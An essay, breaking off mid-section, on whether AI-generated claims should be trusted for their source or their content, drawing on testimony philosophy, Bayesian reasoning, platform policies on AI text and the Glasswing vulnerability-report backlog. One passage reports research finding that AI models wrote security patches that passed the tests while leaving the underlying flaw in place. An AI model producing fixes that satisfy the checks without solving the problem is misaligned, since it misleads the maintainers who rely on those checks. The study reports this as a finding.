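# Should AI-generated claims be trusted by provenance or by content evaluation?

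## Two grounds for believing what one is told

Anyone who asks an AI system a question has to decide whether to believe the answer. Philosophers have argued for centuries about the same decision with human speakers, so this section starts with their arguments.

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a headache and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for her. The answer is no, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. She can judge the chatbot's answer by its *provenance*, which is what produced it, from which sources, and who vouches for it. She would then ask which chatbot it is, how often it is right about drugs, and whether a pharmacist or an official leaflet supports the answer. She can also use *content evaluation*, which means judging a claim by its plausibility, arguments, evidence or proof, without relying on who made it. In that case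 she would ask whether the explanation makes sense and fits what she already knows about painkillers and bleeding. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. For example, a chatbot with an excellent record may give an answer that contradicts everything she has read, or one she has never heard of may give an argument that she can check line by line.

Philosophers use the word *testimony* whenever someone tells another person something and the hearer takes that as a reason to believe it. Courtroom testimony is a special case. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives the everyday examples of people knowing their birthdays because their parents told them and finding a restaurant by asking a man on the corner. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge, but they disagree about how and when people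 learn from it. Whether a chatbot can testify at all is a separate dispute. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) say in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* that it cannot, but the woman with the headache has to decide what to believe either way.

### Reasons first, or belief by default

The main dispute is over what a hearer needs before she may believe a speaker. *Reductionists* hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates the view, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and she must have no unanswered evidence that the claim is false. Reductionists are so called because they think belief in testimony reduces to more basic sources. The hearer perceives the words, remembers that such reports have usually turned out right, and infers that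 this one probably is too.

David Hume gave the classic reductionist account in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He saw no necessary connection between a report and the event it describes. He argued that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that facts usually match reports, and that their confidence should vary with that experience. It should drop when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too forcefully.

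A hearer who took this as a demand to verify testimony in general would never finish, because in subjects like history or medicine she can mostly check one person's word only against other people's. If Bill confirms what Alice said, she needs Carly to vouch for Bill and somebody else to vouch for Carly. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pressed this objection in 1992. A single verdict on all testimony also seems odd, since friends are very reliable about which music they like and often much less so about politics.

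Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, concedes that nobody can establish the general reliability of testimony from scratch, but argues that a hearer needs evidence only about the particular speaker and utterance. This view is known as local reductionism. Fricker divides a speaker's trustworthiness into sincerity and competence, where a competent speaker is one who would not sincerely assert something unless it were so. The hearer should keep assessing both throughout the exchange, often unconsciously, from the speaker's manner and circumstances and from whatever she knows about the person. Fricker allows her to presume sincerity unless she notices signs of insincerity, and to presume competence on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other matters, such as drug interactions, she needs specific knowledge of the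 speaker's abilities.

Critics reply that small children have no such evidence about their parents and yet surely learn from them, and that a traveller who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about the stranger. There is also a problem with the monitoring. Fricker thinks that expert liars are few and that a speaker's manner very often reveals insincerity. But *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which surveys the research on lie detection, reports that people are bad at spotting lies from non-verbal signs, even with training, and even when the liars are three years old. This finding counts heavily against judging sincerity by manner, but much less against judging competence by past accuracy. Chatbot text has no face or tone of voice, so its readers have to rely mostly on judging competence anyway.

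*Anti-reductionists* hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her unless she has a reason to doubt it, even without prior evidence that the speaker is reliable. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that God had given human beings a disposition to speak the truth (the principle of veracity) and a matching disposition to accept what others tell them (the principle of credulity). In Reid's account, children's credulity has no limits, and *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* builds on his remark that people learn to restrain it as they grow up. Coady and other modern defenders add that words could hardly have kept shared meanings if most of what people said with them had been false, so the existence of a common language is a reason to expect truth. They also compare testimony with perception, since nobody has to prove her eyes reliable before believing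 that there is a table in front of her.

The standing objection to a presumptive right to believe what one is told is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher, imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook containing what appears to be a report, in English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report and none about its writers. A simple presumptive right would let her believe it, which seems absurd. Some anti-reductionists therefore add that a hearer must stay alert for reasons to doubt. Fricker replies, with some justice, that a duty to watch constantly for signs of unreliability hardly differs from a duty to assess the speaker. The two camps are therefore close in practice, and they disagree mainly about cases where the hearer has no evidence either way. Someone who asks a medical question of a chatbot she has never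 used is close to that position.

Part of Reid's claim is about psychology, and psychologists have tested it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues told participants that they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants whom the experimenters distracted during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true, as though acceptance came first and rejection took extra work. Sperber and colleagues doubt that this generalises, because it did not matter to participants whether a sentence about Monishnas was false. When Uri Hasson and colleagues later used statements whose falsity would matter to a hearer, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people are always slightly watchful, like pedestrians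 who can walk at ease through a crowd because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. They also object to default trust on logical grounds, since hearers who became critical only when circumstances called for it would already have to be watching to notice those circumstances.

### Who to believe and what to believe

Reductionists and anti-reductionists argue mostly about the speaker. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards the source from vigilance towards the content. A source must be competent and benevolent, meaning that it has genuine information and intends to share it. The same informant can meet these conditions on one topic but not another, or in some circumstances but not others. In their example, an informant is a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one.

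In extreme cases, content alone can settle whether to believe a claim. We can believe a logical proof even from a known liar, as well as a claim that is made true by being said, such as a remark in French that one can say a few words in French. We can also reject a contradiction however honest the speaker is. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed a related case, in which someone who presents an argument wants her audience to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not because they trust her, though they may still need to trust her about the premises.

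Most claims lie between these extremes, and the hearer checks whether they fit what she already believes. She cannot compare a claim with everything she knows, so she uses the few beliefs that came to mind as she interpreted it. If the claim conflicts with those beliefs, what she should do again depends on the source. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, she dismisses the report. If Gil, who looks about 22, says that he is 29, she corrects her guess, because he ought to know. If a friend, Lucy, puts Gil in his early thirties, it is not obvious whether the hearer should revise her view of Gil or of Lucy. To resolve this last kind of conflict, she needs some way to weigh both kinds of evidence on one scale.

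### Four meanings of provenance

"Provenance" can refer to at least four facts about an AI claim: that an AI made it, which system made it, which documents it rests on, and which person endorses it. The case for relying on provenance depends a good deal on which of these one means.

A reader who sees the label "AI-generated" learns only that some AI made the text. *Testing the knowledge of artificial intelligence chatbots in pharmacology* compared seven chatbots on the same 30 questions about antifungal drugs in August 2024. Microsoft Copilot answered 27 correctly, Google's Gemini 19, and the other five fell in between. Those models are long out of date and their scores are no guide to present ones, but the spread matters because a reader who knows only that an answer came from "an AI" cannot tell whether it came from one of the more accurate models or one of the less accurate. A general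 policy of trusting or distrusting AI claims therefore faces the same problem that ruled out a single verdict on all human testimony.

Knowing which system produced the answer is more useful, and it brings the dispute close to Fricker's local version. The reader can ask about the system's record, provided the record concerns the right kind of question. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* scored chatbot statements against a clinical centre's fact sheets on 20 cancer drugs. Gemini averaged 97.6% and Copilot 92.7%, whereas Copilot had ranked above Gemini on antifungals. The two tests used different methods, so the reversal may not be real, but it would be rash to assume that a ranking from one test holds in the other. Accuracy can also differ between versions of the same system. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*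 describes a test on the safety of drugs for kidney patients in which ChatGPT-4 agreed with a standard reference database 81.4% of the time and ChatGPT-3.5 only 64.5%.

The documents behind an answer are provenance in another sense. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* put Thai drug questions to the three systems, and only Copilot named its web sources. They ranged from Britain's National Health Service and a university pharmacy faculty to Pantip, a Thai discussion forum. A reader with such a list can open the pages and examine the evidence, so checking provenance leads to evaluating content. She has to check both whether a page is right and whether the chatbot reported it faithfully. A list of sources does not guarantee accuracy. ChatGPT cited nothing, yet its answers on general product information and adverse effects were fully correct, while Copilot did worse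 on both.

Finally, a person may endorse the claim. If a pharmacist reads the chatbot's answer and tells the woman it is right, she has ordinary testimony from a person with training and a reputation to lose, and the AI's role is much like that of a reference book the pharmacist consulted. The old arguments about sincerity and competence then apply unchanged, but there is a new worry about whether the pharmacist really checked the answer. Someone can consistently care a great deal about who endorsed a claim and little about whether an AI drafted it.

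### Weighing the source against the claim

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, puts source and content on one scale. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that the source asserted the claim.

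Suppose a reader gives a surprising claim a 10% probability before hearing it from a good source, one that asserts such claims 95% of the time when they are true and 5% of the time when they are false. Of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and the source asserts 95 of them, while 900 are false and it asserts 45 of those. So 95 of its 140 assertions are true, or about 68%. The same result follows from multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio, 95/5 = 19, which gives odds of 19 to 9.

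So a source that seems to be "95% reliable" leaves the reader with nearly one chance in three that the claim is false. With the same source, a claim she had thought as likely as not would reach 95%, and one she had given odds of 1 to 99 would reach only 16%. Her judgement of the content goes into the prior odds and her judgement of the source into the ratio. Fricker asks hearers to keep these two judgements separate. They should use the estimate of the speaker's trustworthiness that they had before the incredible remark, since lowering it because the remark is incredible would count the same doubt twice.

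The ratio also requires both percentages. A chatbot that warned of an interaction for every pair of drugs would catch every dangerous combination, but it would be just as likely to warn about a safe one. The ratio would be 1, so a warning would not change the reader's odds.

Hume reached much the same idea without the formula, in his discussion of miracles. He defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, and uniform experience supports every such law. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous still. Hume advised comparing the probability that the witness is deceiving or mistaken with the probability that the event happened, and rejecting "the greater miracle". Langtry's *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous* separates Hume's general rules for extraordinary reports from their application to miracles, and those rules fit the example above.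 The chance that the claim is true and the source asserts it is 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The chance that it is false and the source asserts it anyway is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The reader should lean towards belief, with the reduced confidence that Hume recommended. Hume's own arithmetic was cruder, since he advised subtracting the smaller number of past experiences from the larger instead of multiplying probabilities as Bayes' rule does.

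The comparison should use the probability of *this particular* false report, which can be far smaller than the source's overall error rate. Suppose a newspaper that is right 99% of the time prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets. The prior odds on any number are 1 to 999,999. If the paper's errors are spread evenly over the 999,999 wrong numbers, the chance of it printing this one by mistake is about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is then about 99 million, which raises the odds to about 99 to 1, so the reader can be 99% confident of the number. A yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs interact, has only one wrong answer, so the probability of that false report is the whole error rate.

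The prior odds can also mislead. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and says the prince "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid. But the reports were true. The prince had based his odds on life in a hot climate, and a patient who knows little pharmacology judges the odds of a drug interaction from similarly narrow experience.

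## The case for trusting the source

A reader who knows too little about a subject to judge a claim can ask who is making it. Some philosophers think the source matters because of what a speaker does in telling somebody something. People who run websites and software projects have come to a similar view because machines now produce claims much faster than anyone can check them.

### What a speaker takes on

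Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend the *assurance view* of testimony. Philip Nickel, in a handbook chapter, defines it as the view that people can gain knowledge from others because a speaker who tells them something assures them of it. Reductionists treat a speaker's words as evidence, much like a barometer reading. Moran objects that evidence usually loses its value when someone has planted it. A detective stops counting a footprint as evidence once she learns that someone left it to make her believe a particular thing. Speakers also choose their words to make people believe things, yet hearers know this and still believe them. Moran argues that this is because the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, which gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe than a footprint does.

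An article in The Conversation distinguishes trust from reliance. If Roxy promises to water someone's prizewinning tulips and carelessly lets them die, the owner can rightly feel betrayed, whereas a failed automatic sprinkler can only disappoint. Similarly, a person who says it is raining when she is only guessing lets her hearer down even if she is right, because her guarantee was empty. The article concludes that because ChatGPT cannot take responsibility for anything, it is at best a "truth-ometer" that people may sometimes rely on but should not trust.

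Jennifer Lackey has a good objection to the assurance view. Suppose a man behind a door overhears one colleague tell another that the office will close on Friday. The speaker hasn't assured him of anything, yet he has as much reason to believe her as the colleague she was talking to. And a solemn guarantee from someone who is always wrong about such things gives nobody a reason to believe her. The reason to believe a speaker therefore seems to come entirely from her reliability.

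For AI, the more important claim is a weaker one, that responsibility matters because it is one of the causes of reliability. People who expect to answer for their words tend to take more care over them. In Bayesian terms, a speaker with something to lose is less likely to assert a claim when it is false, which raises the likelihood ratio.

### Text with nobody behind it

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) applies this kind of argument to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. TsviBT is a username on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI research. The essay starts from the obvious objection that if two people publish identical text, the thinking behind it seemingly cannot matter to a reader, who sees only the words.

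TsviBT replies that readers should treat a text according to how it was produced. Someone who makes a claim in public risks some of her reputation. Other people remember how often she was right, and they judge her separately on, say, mathematics and emotional advice. They can ask her what she meant, which alternatives she rejected and where she is least sure, and they can expect her to correct herself if she learns more. A chatbot's answer pasted into a post comes with none of this, and the person who posted it may have no idea why the answer is what it is.

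Readers also need to trace claims back to where they started. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. By the arithmetic of the previous section, if a claim has prior odds of 1 to 9 and each source has a likelihood ratio of 19, two independent sources raise the odds to 361 to 9, or about 98%. If both are repeating a third person, the second report adds nothing, and the probability stays at the 68% reached after the first. Similarly, when ten people paste in the same chatbot's answer, a reader who does not know where they got it will count them as ten independent sources.

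TsviBT also poses a dilemma for anyone thinking of posting AI text. If the text contains something surprising that the poster has not investigated, they do not know enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second step is the weak one, because plenty of people can check a claim competently and still write badly, especially in a foreign language.

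The argument has less force against a chatbot that the reader consults herself. The woman who takes warfarin can ask hers follow-up questions and look up how well that system has answered drug questions, but it faces no consequences for a mistake. TsviBT adds that even if language models turn out to have minds, their text would still not be the testimony of the person who posts it. So anyone who publishes AI text under their own name should be able to vouch for it. European Union law takes a similar approach by exempting text from its AI-labelling duty if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

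By March 2026 LessWrong had based a rule on the essay. The announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited into marked blocks that show the model's name. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. The announcement's reasoning depends only on someone other than the author having produced the words, not on whether models have minds. If readers ask an author why she is so confident of a sentence, she may have to admit that she did not write it and is not confident at all.

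The rule has a large exemption that lets authors use facts, examples and arguments an AI found for them, provided they write the words themselves. AI claims can therefore still appear on the site, but a person must adopt them first, and the hope is that she will think about them while writing. In a discussion of a similar policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that one author can restate an AI's mistaken research in her own words, while another lets an AI draft the wording of research she has checked carefully. That seems right, so having written the words is only weak evidence of having checked the claim.

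Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, complained that LessWrong's rule appeared to cover several of his most widely read posts. He had dictated them, had Google's Gemini write drafts, and then edited the drafts. When an author in the discussion suggested declaring that he stood by the content as much as if he had written it himself, a moderator answered that people, including some of the forum's highly rated members, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true. The detector gave Nanda's posts a score of zero, and the moderators were happy with them.

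### Whether a machine can testify

If testimony requires someone to take responsibility, chatbots cannot give it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that philosophers usually make this assumption, requiring a testifier to intend to convey something, be answerable to others for her rationality and responsibility, and be the kind of thing that can be trusted. Yet a driver who hears from the navigation system that a road is closed believes it. Elizabeth Fricker, the local reductionist discussed in the previous section, calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that passengers can go on believing an announcement after discovering that a machine is speaking.

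Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*, with three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or at least allows the hearer to infer one, as a siren conveys that there is an emergency.
- An AI generates the proposition and algorithms deliver it, with no person directly involved. This excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads. It also excludes a phone that reads out a text message from one's brother, since that is the brother's testimony.
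- Receiving the output feels to the hearer much like receiving testimony from a person. This is a matter of degree, and a talking humanoid robot meets it better than a chat window does.

None of the conditions concerns accuracy. Freiman's full definition of gaining knowledge through AI-testimony adds only that the proposition is true, so a chatbot's lucky guess would count as knowledge under the definition as written. The category describes what the woman with the headache receives from her chatbot, but it includes no criterion for when she should believe it.

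Freiman agrees with the traditional view that a machine cannot bear responsibility, and assigns it to the people and institutions behind the machine, leaving open how to divide it among them. But they may not want that responsibility. OpenAI's website, as The Conversation noted, warned that ChatGPT "may be inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times". Publishing such a warning is roughly the opposite of accepting responsibility for a claim, as Moran's speaker does.

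Philosophers writing in 2026 have mostly asked whether the new category is necessary. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and sees no need for a special concept. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, a student paper, attributes the demand for a human testifier to intuitive bias. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, thinks that present systems probably lack the intentions that testimony requires, but that inventing new concepts for them does little to settle when to rely on them. He suggests modeling an AI *as if* it were a human testifier, while tracking where the comparison holds and where it fails.

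Bell's method gives a sensible result here. The argument that a good record is a reason for belief applies to chatbots as well as people, because it depends only on the record, but the argument that people are careful because they fear for their reputations does not apply, at least not to the chatbot itself.

People can learn from a source that takes no responsibility for its accuracy, as a nurse does when she reads a patient's temperature from a thermometer. But a chatbot's user may lack the nurse's reasons for relying on her source. A thermometer measures one quantity, it tends to err in the same way each time, and its manufacturer has tested it for exactly this use. A chatbot answers questions on all kinds of subjects, and its record on one may not hold for another. Assurance is therefore most valuable when the reader has no relevant record to go on. If the woman with the headache has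 never used the chatbot before, she should give a pharmacist's word much more weight than the chatbot's.

### The cost of checking

The second argument is that people have limited time to check claims, and it does not depend on any theory of testimony. Suppose a volunteer checks error reports for a software project. She has 20 hours a month and each report takes half an hour, so she can check 40. She used to receive 40 a month, of which 20 were right, and she found all 20. Now AI tools bring in another 360 a month, of which 20 are right. The number of correct reports has doubled, but if she picks 40 of the 400 at random, she will find only about four. If she deletes every report an AI wrote, she can check all the others and find 20 again.

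If she deletes the AI reports, she loses 20 correct ones, but she would never have reached most of them anyway. So a policy of refusing claims unread can leave a community with more true claims than a policy of judging each on its merits, even though refusing a single claim this way looks closed-minded.

The result depends on how accurate the AI reports are. If 90% of the 360 AI reports were correct, she should read those first, and her 40 checks would find about 36 correct reports. Refusing them would be her worst choice. Sorting by origin saves time only while origin predicts quality, and it can favor the worse reports once AI improves.

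AI has also removed a practical limit on bad papers, which used to take so long to write that few people wrote many. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers shared before peer review), relied on this limit, and its volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few authors who far exceeded it. In September 2024 arXiv received 20,569 submissions. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

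Some of that growth must be good research, since Boboris says that AI tools have made parts of research faster and easier. But a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council (quoted by Gault, 2026, in the technology site 404 Media). As a result, checking every paper can delay other authors' good papers by days or weeks.

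### Rules about AI text

Wikipedia has gone furthest towards rejecting text because of its origin. In a ballot that ended on 15 February 2026, the German edition's editors voted 208 to 108 to ban text that a language model has created or edited. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that the ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, with exceptions for translation and research, and that editors who repeatedly break it can lose their accounts permanently.

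The English edition followed on 20 March with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, notes that the earlier guideline had only forbidden generating new articles from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to refine their own writing if a person reviews the changes and the model adds no content. The policy's stated reason is the content of AI text, which often violates Wikipedia's core rules, including the requirement for verifiable sources. The pressure for the ban came from editors' workload, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the complaint that reports about language models were leaving them "overwhelmed".

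An encyclopedia that anyone can edit is especially exposed to this problem, because adding a fluent sentence takes seconds, while checking it requires somebody to open the cited source. Still, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a 2025 report from Wiki Education, which trains new editors, found that its participants' use of AI was not necessarily a problem, so the ban also excludes harmless uses.

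arXiv has not banned AI text. It allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, and has instead tightened its rules on who may submit and how much:

- In late 2025 it began to require prior peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science.
- In January 2026 it stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient for new authors, who now need an endorsement from an existing one.
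- In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI output that they have not checked.
- On 1 October it limited everyone to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time.

The endorsement rule and the one-year ban are close to the assurance view. Under the endorsement rule, an established author vouches for a newcomer, and the ban holds every author responsible for the whole paper, however she produced it. Announcing the penalty, Dietterich reasoned that if authors have plainly not checked what a model wrote, readers cannot trust anything else in the paper (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of the "incontrovertible evidence" that arXiv requires, such as references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Moderators find such evidence in the content, then use it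 to judge the source. This test is easy to apply, but it only catches careless authors. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts also doubted that arXiv could police the ban at scale.

Few effects have been measured, and the clearest result so far is discouraging. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its cap on submissions per author. That was a record, about 4% more than in September, so the cap did not immediately reduce the total. One month is too little to judge by, however, and a cap can share moderators' time more fairly among authors even if the total doesn't fall.

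Other preprint servers and forums have tried different rules. SocArXiv, a social science server, refused most papers *about* AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, says that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, and that the policy that replaced it aims to keep out "slop" without spending too much time on each paper. The Effective Altruism Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. According to the EA Forum's LLM policy (2026), some people then wrote unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. In July the forum switched to labels that a detector assigns automatically. The notes are a problem for the assurance view, since they show that people will vouch for text they have hardly touched when they lose nothing by doing so.

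Journals and software projects have set different rules on AI use. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that authors should not list chatbots as co-authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy of the work. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, decided in April 2024 to refuse all contributions made with AI tools.

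### The backlog of software flaws

Software security is the best place to see what happens when an AI's claims are mostly true. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic reports some of the flaws itself to the maintainers of open-source programs, many of whom are volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the outcomes.

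*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a critical review of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. By early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier count by the same firm, found 202 fixed and 2,096 reported in early September. In about two months, the number waiting with maintainers more than doubled, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

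Most of Anthropic's findings had not even reached that stage. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total at 37,966, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that human checking was the bottleneck. Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws at the time, and its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Even with a great deal of money and some of the strongest models in the world, Anthropic could not check its own model's claims as fast as the model made them.

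Most of these reports were not junk. Anthropic puts the share of true positives at 94.2%. VulnCheck doubts the figure, partly because Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. It also points out that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. That is a small sample from one project, and a report can describe a real bug that is not a security risk. Anthropic also says that maintainers who used to receive mostly slop from language models now receive high-quality reports. Both companies have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model.

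The German site KIberblick (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and judged it only partly justified. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Because the ledger records repairs, which can take much longer than confirming a flaw, the backlog also overstates how hard the claims were to check.

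Researchers at the security company 1Password found that handing the repairs to AI did not solve the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route of attack without breaking something else. Some of their fixes passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so passing the tests was not a reliable substitute for an engineer's judgement. Six hard cases do not show how AI would do on routine ones, and stronger models have appeared since.

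AI reports still need checking when AI becomes accurate, but the reason for rejecting them by their origin disappears. A maintainer who deleted every report from Mythos would save a lot of work but leave open real security holes that an attacker with a similar model could find.

### True claims refused unread

Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's cap for much the same reason. She argues that how much science enters the record each month now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science is being done. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have more than two good papers in a month. The cap also counts rejected submissions. Avasthi discloses that she dictated her complaints to Claude, had it organise them into a post, argued with it and revised the result. English Wikipedia would refuse an article written that way, and LessWrong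 would probably want it inside a marked block, although the opinions are clearly hers.

How much a community loses by refusing AI text depends on whether a person can easily make the same claim. Wikipedia loses little, because if a language model drafts a correct sentence about a river, an editor can read the source and write the sentence herself. The encyclopedia then has both the fact and someone who has checked it. A preprint server can lose more, because the result may exist only in the paper it turned away. If the refused text reports a software flaw, the loss can be serious, because perhaps nobody else has noticed the flaw, and users remain at risk until somebody does.

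Readers should also be willing to go through more junk when missing a genuine claim would do more harm. If checking a report takes one hour and a genuine one saves ten hours of later trouble, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one report in ten is genuine. If a genuine report prevents a break-in that would take a thousand hours to clean up, one in a thousand is enough. But a volunteer with 20 hours a month cannot check a thousand reports, however valuable the genuine one would be, so she still needs some way to choose which ones to check.

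Anthropic's answer is the OSS Scanner, which lets projects opt in to regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers who join have chosen a particular source, and they can leave if its reports waste their time. VulnCheck complains, fairly, that the service shifts the work of validating reports from Anthropic to the maintainers. But a maintainer who signs up will soon know how often the scanner is right about her own code, which she couldn't learn from a rule that treats all AI text alike.

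## The case for judging the content

Whether a program has a flaw doesn't depend on who reports it. Anyone who concludes that a bug report is wrong because an AI wrote it commits the *genetic fallacy*, the error of rejecting a claim because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists believe this because of experiments.

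Origin is still evidence when a hearer has little else to go on. If a man gives drug advice by tossing a coin, his likelihood ratio is 1, meaning he is as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true. A hearer would be right to ignore his advice but wrong to conclude that it is false. To count a source's word against a claim, she would need reason to think that the source makes such claims more often when they are false. An unsolicited email promising guaranteed returns probably meets that condition. AI authorship can be a good reason not to take a claim on trust, or not to spend an hour reading it, but it is rarely a reason to believe the opposite.

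### How an argument can replace its author

The best-known defence of judging content is *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk. He imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears surprising statements about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a 14-year-old delinquent. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur gives Barry's statement a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie defends his with an argument that makes several unsupported leaps. Arthur again gives David's statement 90% and Ernie's 10%.

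The two cases differ once Arthur learns what was missing from each. Barry loses nearly all of his advantage if he and Charles go on to give equally good technical arguments and the references check out, but David keeps his even if he and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials. So a listener who knows the speaker's authority still wants to hear the argument, but has little left to learn from the authority after fully knowing the argument.

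Yudkowsky explains the difference with a chain of causes:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts come to believe claims by examining the arguments. A listener who knows only that an expert believes a claim can infer that a good argument for it probably exists, and so the claim is probably true. But if she has examined the argument herself, the expert's belief gives her no further evidence, because it depends on the truth only through that argument.

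His comparison is with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Somebody who knows only that it is night should give a slippery pavement a probability of 9%. Once she sees the sprinkler running, the figure is 90%, and the hour no longer matters. Statisticians say that the sprinkler *screens off* the night from the pavement, meaning that once she knows about the first, learning about the second does not change the probability of the third. Likewise, the argument screens off the expert:

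P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Given the argument, the expert's opinion does not change the probability that the claim is true.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the claims of some kind are true, and that 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones are supported by a good argument. An expert believes 95% of the claims with a good argument and 5% of the rest. A reader who knows only that the expert believes a claim should think it 86% likely to be true. A reader who sees the good argument for herself should think it 90% likely, and hearing that the expert agrees should not change her estimate. The expert accepts 95% of the claims with good arguments whether they are true or false, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

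By the same reasoning, his *disagreement* should not move her either, which is harder to accept because an expert who rejects an apparently good argument often knows of something wrong with it. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that they keep this advantage even after we hear the evidence they considered. He also admits that people can seldom reduce an argument to pure mathematics, and that judging a step may take intuitions built up over thirty years. He would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on Bayesian probability, than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to settle the question.

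### Readers who cannot tell good arguments from bad

Yudkowsky assumes that Arthur knows enough to follow the technical arguments. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often does not.

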